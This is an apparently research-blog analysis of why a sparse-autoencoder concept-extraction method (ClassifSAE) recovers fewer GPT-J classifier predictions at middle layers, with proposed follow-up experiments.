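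ConceptSim generally rose towards the upper layers in both models. In GPT-J it varied more from layer to layer and had local peaks at intermediate depths, near the dip.

Le Bail and colleagues call the decrease "temporary", meaning that it ends at a deeper layer rather than later in training. They studied only the finished classifiers, so it's unknown whether the decrease appears, grows or shrinks during fine-tuning. Bernas and colleagues studied checkpoints from pretraining, which don't show this either.

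The two classifiers differ in size, task and amount of data, so any of these could explain why only one has a dip. Pythia-1B on offensive tweets and GPT-J on news would be the natural comparisons.

### The fall towards the first layers

The overall trend is more surprising than the dip. Le Bail and colleagues expected recovery to fall in the lower layers because the hidden state there doesn't yet contain information about the whole text, so the joint classifier can't easily find features that tell the classes apart. This would explain why one can't classify tweets from an early layer, but not why recovery would fall there, since an accurate reconstruction of the hidden state preserves every prediction even if that state contains nothing about the tweet.

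Early hidden states should also be easy to rebuild. The prompt ends with the same line break for every tweet, and GPT-J encodes a token's position inside attention rather than in the embedding. The last token's vector is therefore identical for all tweets before the first layer, and a constant offset could rebuild it perfectly. A few layers later, the vector probably contains only a little information about the tweet. If rebuilding loses that information, later layers can recover it from the other tokens.

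Sweeps of other models support the first part of this argument. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers DINOv2, an image model with 40 layers and a class token much like BERT's. At each layer, the researchers trained an SAE to rebuild the class token's hidden state and a linear probe to classify images from it. In the early layers, the SAE easily rebuilt the state with few active features, but the probe could not classify the images. The class token starts out the same for every image, so it is easy to rebuild until it has gathered some information.

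Recovery may fall towards the first layers because the rebuilt vector was the only source of information about the tweet. If so, even an exact copy of an early hidden state would lose the prediction, and Le Bail and colleagues' explanation would be correct. Their formula for recovery accuracy passes only this vector to the remaining layers. According to the README of their published code, they also cache and train on only the hidden state tied to the decision, but they don't specify there what happens to the other tokens during evaluation. However, attention in the remaining layers normally needs the other tokens' hidden states, which ClassifSAE cannot rebuild, so the simplest implementation would leave them intact.

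The other possibility is that the rebuilding damages something all the prompts share. If some of the features that the recovery test deletes help represent that an answer should come next, deleting them could disrupt the prediction for every tweet. Comparing the usual rebuilding with one from all the active features would test this. A large difference in the early layers would point to the deletion rather than to missing information about the tweet.

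### How rereading the tweet could produce a dip

If the other tokens' states do stay intact, a dip can appear even though the concepts improve steadily with depth. Let $D_\ell$ be the share of tweets whose label depends on what the last token's state contains about them at layer $\ell$. These are the tweets whose label would change if one replaced the state with its average over all tweets. Let $L_\ell$ be the share of these labels that the rebuilding loses. If the other labels survive, then

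$$\mathrm{RAcc}_\ell = 1 - D_\ell L_\ell$$

With depth, $D_\ell$ should rise, because fewer layers remain that could reread the tweet. At the output, replacing the state with its average gives every tweet the same label. If 30% of the tweets had the other label, $D_\ell$ is 30%. Meanwhile, $L_\ell$ may fall as the hidden state becomes more specialised for the task. The following numbers are invented:

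| Depth | Labels that depend on the state | Share of these lost | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 90% | 98.2% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Late | 30% | 20% | 94% |

Recovery is lowest in the middle layers, although the concepts are worst in the early layers. In the middle layers, the model relies on the last token's state, and the concepts are still poor.

Under this account, recovery in the first layers should be close to 100%, but in GPT-J it is lower. The account could still explain the dip in the middle layers if a separate problem, such as the deletion of shared content, lowers recovery in the first layers.

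### The tentative explanation as an argument

Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the ConceptSim peaks may mark a transitional stage, at which the model has organised its information into coherent concepts but has not yet aligned them tightly with the output. This, they say, would account for the lower recovery at similar depths. The argument has three premises:

1. Concepts are unusually coherent in GPT-J's middle layers.
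2. These concepts are not yet aligned with the output.
3. Concepts that are not aligned with the output preserve fewer predictions.

The local peaks in ConceptSim only weakly support the first premise. ConceptSim scores fall in a narrow range on this dataset, so small changes can look like peaks. At GPT-J's penultimate layer, for example, all five extraction methods score between 0.203 and 0.238.

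The peak and the dip could also share a cause unrelated to alignment. ConceptSim favours narrow concepts, so it tends to rise if the features at one layer happen to be more selective. Fewer features are then available to rebuild each tweet, which could lower recovery. Le Bail and colleagues report the average share of tweets that activate each concept for the penultimate layer, and the same measurement at the other depths would help to test this explanation.

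The second premise is plausible, though they didn't measure it. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, alignment came late, especially with arbitrary labels, so it was low in the early layers as well as the middle ones. If low alignment reduced recovery, recovery should rise with alignment. For recovery to dip in the middle layers, alignment would have to be worse there than in the layers just before, or matter more there. Fine-tuning might have produced such a pattern in GPT-J.

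Coherence and recovery rise together over the full depth of both models. The explanation concerns an exception in one of the two classifiers.

### Direct alignment does not determine recovery

The third premise is false if "aligned" means direct alignment. Take the example from the section on translated alignment. The football tweet has the middle-layer state $(-1, 1.5)$, the remaining layers take $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$, and the label-difference direction is $(1, 0)$. The table shows what happens if one keeps a single concept:

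| Concept kept | Cosine with the label-difference direction | Rebuilt state | Final state | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | $(0, 1.5)$ | $(1.5, 0)$ | 1.5 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 |

The perpendicular concept preserves the original gap of 1.5 exactly. The perfectly aligned one loses it.

A more general argument applies to ClassifSAE. Suppose one rotates all the hidden states at some layer, extracts concepts from the rotated states, and rotates the rebuilt states back before running the remaining layers. The rotation can make direct alignment as high or as low as one likes. But ClassifSAE's training objective depends only on distances between vectors and on linear functions of them. For every solution on the original states, there is a rotated solution with the same activations, the same loss and the same rebuilt states after rotating back. Recovery accuracy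 is therefore the same too. (In practice there may be small differences, because the Adam optimiser treats each coordinate separately.)

So direct alignment can't by itself affect how many predictions ClassifSAE preserves. The two might still be correlated across layers because both change with depth.

What matters is whether the rebuilding loses something that the remaining layers use. For a small error, the change in the score gap is approximately

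$$\Delta\,\text{gap} \approx w \cdot (\hat h_\ell - h_\ell)$$

where $w$ is again the gradient of the gap with respect to the hidden state. The label flips if this change is large enough to reverse the gap's sign. Direct alignment becomes relevant only near the output, where $w$ is close to the label-difference direction, apart from normalisation.

Le Bail and colleagues' explanation could still hold if "the output representation" means the directions that the remaining layers use. The claim is then that ClassifSAE's middle-layer concepts are coherent but miss part of $w$. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why they miss it. There are several possible reasons.

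### Too few concepts

The middle layers might spread the relevant information over more directions than twenty concepts can cover. Suppose the score gap is the sum of $m$ independent cues of equal variance, averages zero and is roughly normally distributed. A rebuilding that keeps $k$ of the cues gives the same label for a share of texts equal to

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

Twenty concepts with one cue each preserve every label if there are 20 cues, 85% of labels if there are 25, and 75% if there are 40. A modest increase in the number of cues at mid-depth could therefore cause a noticeable drop. The formula exaggerates the effect for most classifiers because it puts many texts close to the decision boundary, whereas a confident prediction can stay the same after several cues are lost.

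There is some evidence that middle layers are harder to compress. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studies a transformer trained on sequences of clinical events. The researchers trained an SAE at each of ten depths, numbered 0 to 9, each with 16 active features out of 3,072. The share of variance that the SAEs explained was close to 100% at the input, lowest at layer 6, and partly recovered towards the output. The pattern was the same in two hospital datasets. The researchers interpret the low point as the layer with the most distributed representations. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that effective dimension rose and then fell with depth. However, predictions can be preserved even when explained variance is low, as in the masking experiments of Bernas and colleagues.

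In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 binary classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They selected the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. Probes with more features performed better, and they used 128 features for the best performance and 16 for easier interpretation. This suggests that one or two dozen features often miss some information about a label.

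They also found that ordinary probes, trained on the hidden states themselves, worked best at layer 20 of 42. A middle layer can therefore contain plenty of information about the labels, and a dip in recovery there doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing.

Twenty directions are enough at GPT-J's penultimate layer, where ICA preserves 99.6% of the predictions with that many, while ClassifSAE preserves 93.2%. ICA uses all twenty for every tweet, whereas ClassifSAE's concepts are each active on 10.2% of tweets on average, so a typical tweet has only about two active concepts. The limit may be the number of concepts per tweet rather than the total. ICA might also need more than twenty directions in the middle layers, which would be easy to test because it trains quickly and doesn't use the labels.

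### A classifier that differs from the remaining layers

ClassifSAE learns features from which a linear classifier can predict the labels, but the recovery test uses the model's remaining layers instead. Le Bail and colleagues tried more complex classifiers and found no improvement, which they attribute to the SAE's features already separating the classes well at the penultimate layer. A middle layer has many nonlinear steps after it, so this result may not hold there.

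The mismatch could lower recovery by shrinking a value below the threshold that the later layers use. Suppose a coordinate at a middle layer is 0 for harmless tweets and 3 for offensive ones, and the later layers label a tweet offensive if the coordinate exceeds 2. If the features that ClassifSAE keeps contribute 60% of the coordinate and the features it deletes contribute the rest, the rebuilt value for offensive tweets is 1.8. The later layers therefore label every tweet harmless, even though a linear classifier on the kept features can still separate the classes perfectly. If 30% of the tweets were offensive, recovery accuracy would be 70%.

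In this example, the concepts contain all the information the later layers need, but the signal in the rebuilt state has the wrong strength. Training a new decoder could fix this without changing the concepts.

ClassifSAE could also capture the wrong information. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only Pythia models, Le Bail and colleagues describe adding random noise to each hidden state during training, scaled to 20% of the standard deviation in the batch. If the later layers use a direction along which the states vary much less than that, the noise could hide it from the encoder. A linear classifier could still predict the label from another direction that correlates with it, so its training would not require recovering the hidden one.

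Both problems should generally get worse as more layers remain before the output. They would help explain the fall towards the first layers but not an improvement just before the dip. Explaining a dip requires something else that changes at mid-depth, such as the model's reliance on the last token.

### Unnatural hidden states

A state rebuilt from about two concepts may be unlike any state that a real tweet produces, because it lacks most of the detail about the tweet's length, wording and subject. The later layers may work less well without this detail, even if it is irrelevant to whether the tweet is offensive.

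Normalisation is one way this can happen. GPT-J's layers rescale a hidden state to a standard size before processing it. If the rebuilding has a quarter of the original's variance across coordinates, its standard deviation is half the original's, so rescaling makes everything that remains twice as strong. Even a concept that the rebuilding copies perfectly then reaches the next layer at the wrong strength. The effect is smaller if the constant offset accounts for most of the state's size.

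This would probably also be worse in earlier layers, where an unnatural state has more layers to pass through. As with the linear classifier, that fits the overall trend better than the dip.

One way to tell an unnatural state from missing information is to restore the detail using a different tweet. If $i$ and $j$ are tweets to which the model gives different labels, one can construct

$$\tilde h = \hat h_i + (h_j - \hat h_j)$$

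This state combines the concepts of tweet $i$ with everything in tweet $j$ that the concepts miss. Its size is closer to normal. If the model usually gives this state the label of $i$, the concepts determine the decision. If it usually gives the label of $j$, the decision depends on something the concepts miss.

### Chance

With 2,000 test tweets and a recovery accuracy of 93%, the standard error from sampling is

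$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{2000}} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

For Pythia-1B on news, the standard error at the penultimate layer is about 0.09 percentage points, based on 7,600 texts and a recovery of 99.4%. A bump caused by sampling alone would therefore be much easier to see in GPT-J's curve.

A comparison of two layers can be somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both use the same tweets. If 140 predictions change at each layer and half of them are for the same tweets, the difference between the layers has a standard error of about 0.6 points. With no overlap, the standard error is 0.8. A one-point dip would be unremarkable in either case.

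The dip could also be due to chance, because there are many layers where one could occur. If recovery accuracy varied at random with no trend, each layer would have a one-in-three chance of scoring lower than both of its neighbours. 26 of GPT-J's layers have two neighbours, so there would be about nine such dips on average. An upward trend reduces that number, and a dip that lasts for several layers is less likely to be an accident. The verbal description of the curve doesn't make clear how long this dip lasts.

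Sampling isn't the only source of variation, because training an SAE twice can give different concepts. In the version that Le Bail and colleagues published in March 2026, the main results come from a single random seed. The earlier version averages three seeds and includes some of the same models and datasets:

| Classifier | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, news | 99.4% | 98.8% |
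| Pythia-1B, news | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Pythia-410M, film reviews | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Pythia-1B, film reviews | 96.7% | 94.0% |

These recovery accuracies for ClassifSAE at the penultimate layer differ by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Le Bail and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifiers again and changed the weights in ClassifSAE's loss, so the seeds explain only part of the difference. Still, recovery accuracy is clearly sensitive to details of training, which could easily cause a small dip in one sweep.

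The small tweet dataset adds to the problem. The earlier version uses ten million training examples for each SAE, repeating the texts as often as necessary. Reaching that number with 12,000 tweets would mean repeating each one more than 800 times, which could lead the SAE to memorise details that don't carry over to new tweets. How much it memorises could vary by layer, and comparing recovery on the training and test tweets at each layer would show whether it does.

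Chance is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. The others deserve little weight until someone repeats the sweep with several seeds.

### Near-perfect recovery in BERT

Zhao and colleagues found no comparable fall in BERT. They used HI-Concept to extract ten concepts from a model fine-tuned on AG News, at layers 3, 6 and 9 and at the penultimate layer. Recovery accuracy was close to 100% at all four layers, and was slightly higher at layer 6, halfway through the model, than at the penultimate layer. Several measures of coherence, or how well a concept's keywords belong together, generally rose with depth.

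The result fits the idea that ClassifSAE's linear classifier causes the lower recovery at earlier layers, since HI-Concept trains through the remaining layers instead. It also shows that a few concepts can sometimes describe a fine-tuned model's middle layers.

But the comparison is less direct than it looks. Zhao and colleagues describe the whole article with ten concept scores for the classification token at the penultimate layer, but with ten scores for every token at the intermediate layers. An average article has 43 words, so the reconstruction at those layers can use more than 400 numbers instead of ten. ClassifSAE uses about twenty numbers for one token at every depth.

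Part of the recovery may also come from HI-Concept's trained decoder rather than its concepts, a problem Kumar and Ahuja found with ConceptSHAP. Running HI-Concept with random concepts at each of the four layers would show how much the decoder contributes.

The model and the task also differ, and measurements at only four depths could miss a narrow dip. Evidence about the dip in GPT-J therefore has to come from measurements of that model.

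### An experiment to separate the explanations

The first step is to repeat the GPT-J sweep with several seeds. *ClasSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs that learn from class labels, trained every architecture with five seeds, reported the standard deviations, and included a control with randomly permuted labels. Running the same control on ClassifSAE would show how many predictions stay the same when the joint classifier has nothing useful to learn.

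Training an SAE with each of five seeds at each of GPT-J's 28 layers would produce 140 SAEs. ClassifSAE took 14 minutes to train for Llama on news. At that rate, training all 140 would take about 33 hours on one processor, not counting evaluation.

The evaluation should keep the other tokens' states intact, and its description should mention this. As a check on the code, an exact copy of the hidden state should give 100% recovery at every layer. Replacing the state with its average over the training tweets identifies the test tweets whose label depends on that state. Counting how many labels ClassifSAE recovers on these tweets alone removes the advantage that early layers get because later layers can still use information from the tweet's other tokens.

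If a dip remains, four further measurements would help to locate the cause:

- **More directions.** Run ICA with 20, 50 and 100 components at every layer. ICA is a better choice here than HI-Concept, which failed to train properly with 50 or 100 concepts when Zhao and colleagues tried it at BERT's penultimate layer.
- **A new decoder.** Freeze ClassifSAE's concept activations and train only a linear decoder, using the output of the remaining layers. Do the same with random concept directions, so that one can subtract whatever the decoder achieves by itself.
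- **Exchanged remainders.** Combine the concepts of one tweet with what they leave out of another, as in the formula for $\tilde h$, and record whose label the model gives.
- **The lost part of the score gap.** Compute $w$ for each tweet and compare $w \cdot (\hat h_\ell - h_\ell)$ with the original gap. This takes one backward pass per tweet and gives $w$ at every layer.

The explanations predict different results:

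| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Chance | The dip changes place or disappears with other seeds |
| Rereading | The dip disappears among tweets whose label depends on the state |
| Too few concepts | ICA with 20 components also dips, and with 100 it doesn't |
| Mismatch with the linear classifier | ICA with 20 components has no dip, and a new decoder removes ClassifSAE's |
| Unnatural states | The model usually follows the tweet that supplied the concepts, and recovery is higher than with the remainder left out |
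| Concepts that miss what later layers use | A new decoder doesn't help, and the model often follows the tweet that supplied the remainder |

More than one explanation could be true. A new decoder might also compensate for unnatural states by adjusting the size of the reconstruction, so telling the two explanations apart requires swapping the remainders.

To test the role of alignment, one would also apply the output head directly to each layer's hidden states and calculate the cosine between $w$ and the label-difference direction. Le Bail and colleagues' explanation predicts that both measures are low at the dip and higher in the deeper layers, but most models would be expected to show that pattern even without a dip. Comparing seeds at the same layer would be more informative. All the seeds share one classifier, so the hidden states and their alignment with the output head are identical,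 and any difference in recovery must come from the concepts. If the seeds with low recovery are those whose concepts lose the most along $w$, the concepts are misaligned with what the remaining layers use.
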